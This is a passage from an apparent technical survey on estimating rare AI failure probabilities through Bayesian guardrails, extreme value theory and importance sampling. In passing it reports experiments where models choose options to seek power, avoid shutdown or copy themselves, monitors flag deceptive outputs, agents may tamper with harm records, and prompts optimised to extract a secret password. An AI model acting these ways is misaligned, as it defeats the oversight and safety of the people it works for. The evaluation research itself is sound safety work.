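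In the table, the shares are 100% for A, 22% for B, 8.2% for C and 2% for D. For 90% confidence, α must be below 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5%. An α of 2.4% excludes D and gives a bound of 30%. For 95% confidence, α must be below 1.25%, so D stays in and the bound rises to 90%. At 90% confidence, the paper's simpler bound divides the largest product in the table by 0.025, which gives 96%.

The guarantee allows infinitely many theories, but for any fixed α it covers only finitely many possible true theories. With δ = 1% and α = 1 in a million, the true theory must have a prior weight above 1 in 10,000, and fewer than 10,000 theories can have that much. If the prior halves with every bit of a theory's description, a true theory 1,000 bits long has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Covering it would require an α so small that we would keep almost every theory the data have not completely ruled out. The Occam and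 PAC-Bayes bounds for chosen models, by contrast, loosen only logarithmically as the prior weight shrinks, and they don't require the hypothesis space to contain a true theory.

### Exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten on-off features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features added to an arm's average reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was a theory, and all the theories started with equal weight. The machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 actions for each setting.

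With α close to 1, the cautious guardrail rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary weighted average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. Since each theory had a prior weight of 1/1,024, the theorem's guarantee applies only when α is below about 0.001. At larger values of α, the bound still held much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, a large α usually led to an underestimate of that chance.

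A guardrail that used the true theory and accepted any action with a risk of up to 10% still let the machine explode often, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

The data may also not distinguish harm from recorded harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records it. As long as the recording works, both fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value, and a small enough α keeps both theories with high probability. If an agent tampers with the records, the second theory fits better and the first loses weight. The guardrail can try to block the first attempt at tampering if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

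### When a trained network replaces the exact calculation

Nobody can calculate exact weights for a realistic set of theories, so a neural network would have to approximate them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training could produce a network that systematically underestimates harm. Its Predictor assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language and is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the exact probabilities given a fixed set of data. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of harm too much.

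The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even with this guardrail, raise the odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit. Its theorem states that at every step of training

P(Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

Untrained Predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase a group's share of dangerous Predictors. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, for example, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

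The short proof requires only that C is finite and that training never reaches Predictors that had zero probability at the start. But the result is useful only if C × R is small. To make this plausible, the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues adds three conditions. Training must never reward a Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. The prior and the data must not have been chosen to steer events. The harm must require many coordinated errors, because the theorem is not meant to cover disasters that follow from one accidental error.

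A separate condition is that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor were perfect. Limiting the risk of each answer is not enough, because small increases in risk could accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers raised the natural logarithm of the odds of harm by 0.01, and these increases added up, the odds would rise by a factor of about 22,000.

The paper illustrates why R might be small with a hypothetical mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users through 100 wrongly approved replies each. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. This is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure could be far too low, because a shared blind spot could cause all the errors at once, as hard inputs did for Knight and Leveson's programs. If 1% of Predictors had such a blind spot, R would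 be at least 1% for some group. According to the paper, neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, and experiments could refute a claim that R is small but not certify it.

Even a Predictor that matched the exact posterior perfectly could miss a hazard that the data do not reveal. As in the 2024 paper, the set of theories must contain a correct one for the posterior to concentrate on it. The 2026 paper defends this assumption by allowing theories of any length, written in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which can express every known scientific model.

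### Does enough data correct any prior?

The i.i.d. result on guardrails rests on a theorem that Doob published in 1949. Suppose the true theory is drawn from the prior and generates i.i.d. data. Under mild conditions, the posterior converges to the truth for almost every theory, meaning that the exceptions have total prior probability zero. So in a countable set of theories, the posterior converges to the truth whenever the true theory has positive prior weight.

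Doob's theorem allows exceptions for a set of hypotheses with zero prior probability, and when there are uncountably many hypotheses, that set may include the truth. For example, an assessor whose prior is uniform on failure rates from 0 to 50% gives zero probability to all higher rates. If the true rate is 70%, the posterior will approach 50% instead, which is consistent with the theorem.

In 1963, Freedman constructed priors that give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, however small, but whose posterior settles on a wrong theory. Suppose, for example, that there are infinitely many kinds of query, and kind k has true probability 1/2ᵏ. For each N, the prior includes a theory that is almost right but says that kinds above N never occur. The prior also gives half its weight to a rival theory in which kind k has probability 2/3ᵏ.

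After 1,000 queries, users will typically have sent a query of about kind 10, which refutes every nearly correct theory with a smaller N. By then the rival's likelihood is about 10⁵¹ times smaller than the truth's, but no query has refuted it. If the prior weights of the nearly correct theories fall fast enough as N grows, the ones not yet refuted have even less weight than the rival. The posterior then converges to the rival, which underestimates the probability of kind 20 by a factor of about 1,700. This error matters if the dangerous queries are among the rare kinds.

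Freedman proved in 1965 that, when observations can take infinitely many values, the posterior converges to the truth for only a topologically small set of pairs of truth and prior. Diaconis and Freedman found in 1986 that convergence can also fail in an ordinary-looking task, estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape. With one natural prior and certain true distributions, the estimate keeps oscillating between two wrong values.

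Some infinite-dimensional priors are still reliable despite these results. Schwartz showed in 1965 that the posterior concentrates around the truth if the prior gives positive probability to theories arbitrarily close to the truth in relative entropy, KL(truth‖theory). The nearly correct theories in the example are not close in this sense, because each gives probability zero to something that can happen, which makes its relative entropy infinite.

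### When two people's forecasts merge

Blackwell and Dubins proved a related result about forecasts in 1962. Suppose Bob gives positive probability to every event that Alice does. Then Alice is certain that, as they observe the same data, their forecasts will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities, over all events in the entire future, will tend to zero. The data need not be i.i.d.

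The priors from the opening example show why the direction matters. Alice has the uniform prior, while Bob puts half his weight on "never fails" and spreads the other half uniformly. Alice gives zero probability to a system that never fails, so she is certain that a failure will eventually occur. That failure would rule out Bob's extra hypothesis and make their forecasts identical.

If the system never fails, that moment never comes. After 10,000 clean tests, Alice still gives a probability of 100% to an eventual failure, while Bob gives 0.01%. More clean tests will not change Alice's figure. But for any fixed number m of future queries, her probability of seeing no failure is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which approaches the correct value of 1 as the number of clean tests n grows. A prior can therefore give good short-term forecasts but be permanently wrong about whether a catastrophe will ever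 happen.

### When the truth is outside the hypothesis space

If no theory in the space is true, the posterior may never settle. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the prior is split equally between a bias towards heads and an equal bias towards tails. Suppose each theory gives its favoured side a 60% chance. Each head then multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a difference of 100 between heads and tails is typical, which gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 for one of the wrong theories. The favoured theory changes infinitely often, so an observer will be almost certain of each wrong theory again and again.

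When the data are i.i.d. and one theory is closer to the truth than the others in relative entropy, the posterior generally converges to that theory. But the closest theory overall may estimate rare harm badly. Suppose the true harm rate is one in a million queries. Theory A puts it at one in a billion, while theory B has the correct rate but predicts ordinary outputs slightly less well. A's error about harm adds only about 8.5 millionths of a bit per query to its relative entropy. If B's predictions of ordinary outputs are worse than A's by more than that, the posterior converges to A, which underestimates the harm rate by a factor of 1,000. Using the most pessimistic plausible theory may not help, because B eventually loses so much weight that any fixed α excludes it.

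## Can the worst failures seen in testing predict worse ones?

A model can pass a test and still come close to failing it. Many tests measure how close with a score, such as the toxicity of an output or the probability that a given query produces a failure (the query risk). If the highest scores among 1,000 test queries follow a regular pattern, a developer can extend that pattern to estimate the highest score among a million queries.

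Extreme value theory studies when the largest values observed so far can predict larger ones. Engineers have long used it to choose the height of flood defences from a few decades of water levels. Its main theorems show that the upper ends of very different distributions have nearly the same shape, which can be described with two or three numbers. By assuming this shape, testers can estimate levels that no test has reached, but they can check the assumption only in the range of scores they have observed.

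### The largest of many scores

Suppose a score exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ. The chance that n independent scores are all below ln n + x is then (1 − e⁻ˣ/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−e⁻ˣ) as n grows. The largest score therefore grows like ln n, while its spread stays about the same. Its median is about 7.3 for 1,000 scores and 14.2 for a million.

The maximum grows differently for other distributions. If the score exceeds t with probability 1/t², the median of the maximum is about 38 for 1,000 scores and 1,200 for a million. If the score is uniform between 0 and 1, the maximum approaches 1 as the number of scores increases.

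The Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem covers all three cases. Take the largest of n i.i.d. scores, subtract some number bₙ and divide by some positive number aₙ. Suppose that, for a suitable choice of these numbers, the distribution of the result settles down as n grows, and that the limit is not just a single value. Then, apart from a change of origin and unit, the limit must have the form

P(rescaled maximum ≤ x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

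where ξ is the tail index, which is higher for heavier tails. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e⁻ˣ), known as the Gumbel distribution. The tail index is 0 in the first example, 0.5 for the score with probability 1/t², and −1 for the uniform score.

The central limit theorem is a similar result for averages, which approach the same bell curve for any distribution with a finite variance. The theorem for maxima applies only when a limit exists. No choice of aₙ and bₙ works, for instance, for the number of heads before the first tail in a series of coin tosses. But Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, note that a large majority of well-known distributions meet this condition.

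### Scores above a threshold

A thousand scores have only one maximum, so looking at maxima alone wastes most of the data. The Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem, from the 1970s, uses every exceedance, meaning every score above a high threshold u. Under the same condition as before, and with the same tail index ξ, the chance that an exceedance passes the threshold by more than y is approximately

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

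This is the generalized Pareto distribution, and the approximation improves as the threshold rises. The scale σ sets the unit for measuring the excess. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so the probability is divided by about 2.7 each time the excess y grows by σ.

The tail index ξ matters most far above the threshold. With ξ = 0, about one exceedance in 22,000 passes the threshold by more than 10 scale units, compared with one in 36 with ξ = 0.5. With ξ = −0.2, none can, because the distribution ends 5 scale units above the threshold.

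*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) fits this distribution to the losses of a program that learns by trial and error. It notes that the average loss in the tail is finite when ξ is below 1. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of ξ for wars was above 1.

Testers must also choose the threshold, because the theorem does not determine how high it must be. If the threshold is too low, the theorem may not be a good approximation. Raising it improves the approximation but leaves fewer exceedances to estimate from.

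### From one in a hundred to one in a million

Suppose a share q₀ of all scores exceeds the threshold u. Solving the generalized Pareto formula for the level x that a much smaller share q exceeds gives

x = u + (σ/ξ)((q₀/q)^ξ − 1)

If one score in 100 exceeds the threshold, the estimated excess over it, in scale units, is:

| Tail index | 1-in-1,000 level | 1-in-10,000 level | 1-in-a-million level |
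|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 26.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 18 | 198 |

At the 1-in-1,000 level, the largest estimate is little more than twice the smallest. At the 1-in-a-million level, it is 47 times the smallest.

The tail index is hard to estimate this precisely. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses Smith's 1987 result that the usual estimate from k exceedances has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k. With 10,000 tests and a 1-in-100 threshold, there are about 100 exceedances. If the true tail index is zero, the standard error is 0.1, and a 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2. The 1-in-a-million level could therefore be anywhere from 4.2 to 26.5 scale units above the threshold, even if the formula fits perfectly and we know the scale. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 150,000 tests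 and still leave a range from 7.4 to 11.7 scale units.

*Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model* estimates the tail index from the yearly maxima of total energy in a simulated atmosphere, for which more data were available for comparison. In the worst cases, the uncertainty was 21% of the estimate with 1,000 maxima, 45% with 300, and several times the estimate with 100 or 50. In one unlucky case, the estimate from 50 maxima was positive, which is physically impossible for the total energy.

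### A line through the ten riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory to forecast the highest query risk in a large deployment from the highest query risks in a small evaluation. Even if no test query produces a failure, the query risks measure how close each query came to producing one.

They first convert each query risk p to a score,

score = −log(−log p)

using natural logarithms. Query risks can span many orders of magnitude but cannot exceed 1. The score has no upper limit, so a line through the scores can continue indefinitely without ever predicting a probability above 1.

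They then take the ten highest scores. For each one, they calculate the logarithm of the share of evaluation queries that score at least as high, and they fit a straight line to the ten points by least squares. To forecast a deployment of n queries, they extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds and convert that score back to a probability.

In the Gumbel case, where the tail index is zero, the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line.

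Suppose the top 1% of queries have a query risk of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so the score rises by 0.41 when queries are ten times rarer. The top 0.001% are a hundred times rarer still, so extending the line gives a score of −2.22 + 2 × 0.41, or about −1.41, which corresponds to a query risk of 0.017.

One can also work directly with the exponents. From 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing 4 by 1.5 gives 2.67 for the top 0.01%, and dividing by 1.5 again gives 1.78 for the top 0.001%, which is a failure probability of 10^(−1.78), or about 0.017. The riskiest query in a deployment of 100,000 should therefore produce a failure about once in 60 attempts, although the failure probabilities of the riskiest 0.1% of test queries started at one in 10,000.

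The highest query risk in a deployment also depends on which queries users happen to send. Even if the line in this example were exactly right, the highest risk among 100,000 queries would lie between 0.7% and 8.8% nine times out of ten.

Jones and colleagues expect a tail index of zero partly because of an analogy with training. During training, the logarithm of a model's average error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing used. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation, so they suggest that it may follow a similar pattern. They add that the maxima of many distributions converge to a Gumbel distribution. Neither argument rules out a different tail index, so the main evidence for the method is how well its forecasts match real data.

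### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used requests for hazardous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had not been trained to refuse wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The researchers calculated the probability that a model would answer each query with one particular sentence containing the information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and compared each forecast with the highest probability they measured.

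Their baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores, not just the top ten. They call it log-normal because −log p is then log-normally distributed.

| Result | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the highest query risk, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

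An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Across all settings, 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. Most of the probabilities were very small, so the average absolute error was below 0.02. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

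Increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the line's average error by 0.68 powers of ten, but the baseline's by only 0.08. With 100 evaluation queries and a deployment of 10,000 queries, the baseline was slightly better.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a query's risk would exceed a fixed level, such as 50%, that few or no evaluation queries had reached. They measured risk here as the probability of a single key word, which is higher than the probability of a whole sentence. The line's average error was about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline. Underestimates had large effects here because a modest error in a rare query's score can greatly distort the estimated number of such queries.

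The probability of one fixed sentence is a narrow measure, because a model can give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and checked for a key word. Their forecasts of the highest query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, and 75% were right about whether it would exceed 50%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) also estimates query risk by sampling, and reports that extreme value theory then accurately predicts both average and worst-case harm on unseen queries.

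In another experiment, without hostile users, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job, such as sales or medical advice. With each prompt in place, the model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself elsewhere. The line's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most to a developer, where no evaluation prompt had made the bad option more likely than not, with errors of 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the baseline. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour on open-ended tasks.

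Their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their evaluations. They expect forecasts for billions of queries to need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but they did not test this, because measuring the true risks would have been too expensive. They also did not test how accurate the forecasts are when attackers change their queries in response to the model's answers.

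### Four models whose heavy tails disappeared

Jones and colleagues assumed a tail index, while Zhou's paper examines what happens when researchers estimate it, and in particular whether two language models with similar average scores can have differently shaped tails. Four open models, with 3 to 12 billion weights, each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test of toxic language. A classifier called Detoxify scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1.

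Before the full runs, Zhou set out five conditions, called gates, that any comparison of two models' tail indices would have to meet:

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Similar averages | A confidence interval for the difference in mean score lies within a set margin |
| Similar severity | The same holds for the average of the worst tenth of scores |
| Sample size | Each model has at least 500 exceedances |
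| Fit | A statistical test does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution for either model |
| Stability | Each tail index changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentiles |

A pair that passes all five gates counts as different only if the confidence intervals for the two tail indices do not overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10.

Smith's formula gives the number of exceedances needed to detect a difference Δ between two tail indices near zero. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it is about

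2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

Detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 1,570 exceedances per model, or about 31,400 prompts per model if the threshold is the 95th percentile. In simulations with 1,500 exceedances, Zhou's stricter rule for calling two models different detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials, but detected a difference of exactly 0.10 in less than half.

A pilot with 2,000 prompts shows why the sample size matters. Zhou added random noise to one model's inputs, and its estimated tail index rose from 0.69 to 0.97. The difference of 0.28 looked large, and the generalized Pareto distribution passed the goodness-of-fit test both times. But each estimate used only 100 exceedances, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of only 0.009.

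These high values were an artefact. The four models' estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, which would mean very heavy tails, but a score that cannot exceed 1 cannot have a positive tail index. The scores of very toxic outputs pile up just below 1, and the generalized Pareto distribution fitted three of the four models badly. At a higher threshold, one model's estimate fell to −1.01. Zhou then replaced each score s by its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. At the 99th percentile on this scale, the distribution fitted all four models, and their tail indices were between −0.18 and 0, so none of the tails was heavy.

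A tail index therefore depends on the choice of score as well as on the system. If a score has an exponential tail, its tail index is 0, but the exponential of that score has a tail index of 1. A light tail in the logit of toxicity does not imply a light tail in the harm that toxic outputs cause, because harm may rise much faster than the score.

The choice of threshold produced another false positive. On the logit scale, one pair of models appeared to differ at the 97th percentile (by 0.139) but not at the 95th, 96th, 98th or 99th. The stability gate rejected this result. A researcher who checked only one threshold, or reported only the most striking one, could have published it.

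No pair of models passed every test, but this is weak evidence that tail shapes are the same. Only one pair had similar enough averages and severity to be compared at the final threshold, and its tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the minimum of 0.10. Zhou does not claim that the generalized Pareto distribution is unsuitable for language models, and notes that the protocol has not yet confirmed a genuine difference on real data.

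### What ten points can determine

Jones and colleagues avoid some of these problems. Their score, like the logit, has no upper limit at which values can pile up. They also fit a straight line, which amounts to assuming that the tail index is zero on their scale instead of estimating it. This makes the forecasts more stable, but ten points are far too few to check the assumption. By Smith's formula, the standard error of a tail index estimated from ten exceedances is about 0.32 when the true value is zero. An estimate of zero would then be compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.6.

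Much smaller departures from zero change the forecast. In the earlier example, keep the query risks of the top 1% and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and vary only the tail index of the scores:

| Tail index of the scores | Forecast query risk for the top 0.001% |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 17% |

Even if the tail index is exactly zero, the slope of the line is uncertain. With ten exceedances, its typical error is at least about 1/√10, or 32%. A slope that is 32% too low or too high would change the forecast from 1.7% to 0.5% or 4.2%.

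*Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series* (2025) gives a condition under which its intervals for extreme levels have the right coverage in large samples. The logarithm of the extrapolation ratio must be small compared with the square root of the number of exceedances. Going from the top ten of 900 queries to the top one of 90,000 is a thousandfold extrapolation, with a logarithm of 6.9, while the square root of ten is 3.2. The condition is for a method that also estimates the tail index, so it doesn't apply directly to a line with a fixed index, but it suggests that ten points can support little extrapolation when the index isn't assumed.

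The evidence for the ten-point method is therefore its record on held-out queries. That record is good for deployments up to a hundred times larger than the evaluation, with similar queries, but it does not cover deployments a million times larger. Fitting the line to the top 50 or 100 scores would make it less noisy, but in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the top 100 reach down to the 90th percentile, where the tail may not yet be straight. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates and testing which extreme-value distribution fits.

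### A mechanism that the tests never trigger

In their summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. In summer, many lakes have a warm upper layer of nearly even temperature, with a thin layer just below it where the temperature drops sharply. Measurements from the upper layer would show a smooth pattern and lead to the wrong prediction.

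A model's failures can have a similar structure. The earlier example could also include a rare kind of query that makes up one query in 50,000 and has a query risk of 90%. It might combine an unusual language with an unusual topic, or contain a hidden trigger that someone planted during training. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of these. In that case, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, the line fits as well as before, and the forecast for the highest query risk among a million queries is 6.5%. But a million queries would include about 20 of the rare kind, and the model would fail on about 18 of them.

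A better curve or a test of fit would not solve the problem, because an evaluation that misses the rare queries gives the same results whether or not they exist. Hidden failures make expected harm impossible to bound for the same reason. A larger evaluation helps only if it is large enough to include a rare query, and by the rule of three, a 95% chance of including one takes about 150,000 queries.

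This does not contradict the theorems of extreme value theory, which describe what happens as the threshold rises without limit. A threshold that one query in 100 exceeds may be much too low for the limiting shape to appear. Engelke and colleagues note more generally that regions without data provide no information, so any statistical guarantee there needs additional assumptions.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse how such a rare kind of input, noise in the ranking and the curvature of the tail cause errors in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. The ranking noise arises because the method plots the highest of 1,000 scores as if one query in 1,001 exceeded it. On a logarithmic average, only about one query in 1,800 does. The fitted scores therefore tend to rise too quickly, and a forecast from ten points tends to be too high. This may explain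 why Jones and colleagues overestimated the risk more often than they underestimated it.

The forecast is too low if the scores of rarer queries rise faster than a straight line, and too high if they rise more slowly. If the evaluation misses a rare kind of input that occurs in deployment, this also lowers the forecast, and there is no general limit to how much.

Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates on real prompts. They took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. In one example, chosen because its error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was about one-sixtieth of the highest probability among 2,050 others. A developer therefore cannot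 rely on the tendency to overestimate as a safety margin.

### Training a model to fail predictably

If common inputs carry little information about rare ones, a better forecasting method cannot supply the missing information. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, so that its highest scores lie closer to a straight line. At each training step, they randomly split a large pool of inputs into a small set, which stands in for evaluation, and a larger set, which stands in for deployment. They forecast the highest scores in the larger set from those in the small one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

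Training could make a model's failures more predictable by making the model fail more often. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any part of an adjustment that would directly raise an input's risk score. Training also limits changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

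One test of the method used a password game in which users tried to extract a secret password from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model instructed never to reveal it. Most of the prompts came from standard templates, but 0.32% contained text optimised to break the model. The small sets of 44 prompts usually included no optimised ones, while the large sets of 891 usually included at least one.

On passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. Ordinary safety training, which lowers the risk on every prompt, reduced it less than sixfold, and so did correcting the forecasts afterwards without changing the model. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of leaking the password by about 40 orders of magnitude.

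The advantage was less clear for an agent that had to reach a goal on a grid. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, so an evaluation of 96 layouts usually included none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 included about three. The method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and training the agent only to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. When the researchers also corrected the forecasts afterwards, the factors were 52 for the method and 26 for training the agent only to perform better.

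A milder version of the method leaves the model almost unchanged. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder version of the password game and by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, where forecasts improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets.

A model could also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model with 4 billion weights. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model leaked it in none.

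The largest model the researchers trained had 8 billion weights, and the two main experiments used artificial inputs. Training also requires scores for sets as large as the deployments it simulates, and the new sets used for testing contained only the kinds of input used in training. The optimised prompts and the layouts with traps were rare in each evaluation, but the training sets contained them. A kind of failure that is missing from the training sets does not affect the forecast error during training, so the method does not train the model to change how it fails in those cases.

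## How can a failure probability too small to observe be measured?

Extreme value theory forecasts the risk of unseen queries from a trend. A tester who knows exactly which distribution the queries or outputs come from can instead estimate the failure probability under that distribution directly. Physicists and engineers have long done this for events that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. They sample from a different distribution, or steer the sampling in stages, and then correct the result. Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to language models, with mixed results.

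### The cost of plain sampling

Suppose a failure has probability p, and a tester draws n independent samples. The expected number of failures is np. For small p, the actual number typically varies by about √(np), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). An error of 10% requires 100 expected failures, which for p = 10⁻⁶ means 10⁸ samples. An error of 30% still requires about 11 million. A failure that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many samples for the same relative error.

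*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports that safety evaluations of leading models work this way in practice. For OpenAI's o1 model, a monitor flagged 0.17% of completions from 100,000 synthetic prompts as deceptive. With one completion per prompt, that is about 170 flags, enough to estimate the flag rate to within about 8% of its value. Another evaluation found no case of a certain kind of cheating in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, this is compatible with any rate up to about 1 in 900. Such a result cannot show whether safety training has made a failure ten or a thousand times rarer.

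### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling draws from a proposal distribution q, under which failures are more common than under the real distribution p. With B(x) as the judge's verdict (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), the failure probability is

P = Σ p(x) B(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × B(x)

The fraction in brackets is the density ratio. To estimate P, the tester draws samples from q, scores each failure as its density ratio and every other sample as zero, and averages the scores. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly P for any number of samples, as long as q gives positive probability to every failure that p can produce.

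Suppose failures have probability 10⁻⁶ under p and 10% under q, and q produces the various failures in the same proportions as p. Each failure then has a density ratio p/q of 10⁻⁵. A thousand samples from q contain about 100 failures, and the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁵/1,000, or 10⁻⁶, with a relative error of about 10%. Sampling from p would take about 100 million samples to reach the same accuracy.

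The variance of the estimate from n samples is

(1/n) × [Σ p(x)² B(x)/q(x) − P²]

The variance of the importance sampling estimate is large if the proposal distribution q makes some failure much less likely than the real distribution p does. The variance is zero if q(x) = p(x)B(x)/P, which is p restricted to failures. Every sample is then a failure with density ratio P, so a single sample gives the failure probability P exactly. Nobody can use this ideal proposal directly, because calculating its density ratios requires knowing P. Practical methods are designed to approximate it.

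### A wrong answer with a small error bar

The main danger is a proposal that rarely produces one kind of failure. Suppose again that the true failure probability is 10⁻⁶, but a fifth of the failures are in English and the rest in Swahili. The proposal produces English failures in 10% of samples and Swahili failures in one of every 100,000.

A thousand samples will contain about 100 English failures, each with a density ratio of 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 99% probability, they will contain no Swahili failures. The estimate is then about 2 × 10⁻⁷ with a standard error of about 10%, although the true value is five times higher. In the other 1% of runs, a Swahili failure with a density ratio of 0.08 raises the estimate to about 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is 80 times too high. The average over all runs is correct, but a tester sees only one run. Because the tester calculates the standard error from the failures that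 appeared, it does not reflect the ones that were missed.

A common precaution is to draw a tenth of the samples from the real distribution, so that no density ratio can exceed 10. This prevents extreme overestimates, but it would change almost nothing here, because 100 real samples have practically no chance of containing a failure of either kind. To guarantee an upper bound on the failure probability, the tester would need to know a limit on the density ratio of unseen failures. Even if that limit were known to be 0.08, unseen failures could still have a real probability of up to 0.08 × 3/1,000, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, by the rule of three.

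Reichherzer and colleagues measured this effect. They fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B to write secure code and tested its code for security flaws. For one programming task, direct sampling found 21 failures, a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Importance sampling with about 1,000 outputs estimated the rate at only 1.3% of that value, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2%. The proposal had produced failures, but none matched any of the 21 failing programs. On another task, also with no matches, the estimate was 11 times too high, though direct sampling had found only five failures.

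In seven of the twelve cases of this kind, at least 90% of the directly sampled failures also occurred under the proposal. In those seven, the importance sampling estimates were within a factor of 1.6 of the direct count. But an auditor can't check the overlap without first collecting failures by direct sampling, which is the step importance sampling is meant to avoid.

The paper's preferred estimator extrapolates a trend in the failure rate instead of reweighting samples. Its estimate was 31% too high on the task where importance sampling missed nearly everything, and within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of 41 cases. It did worse than importance sampling where the overlap was nearly complete, and in one case its estimate was five times too high. All the cases involved short pieces of code from one model.

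### One in a million as six steps of one in ten

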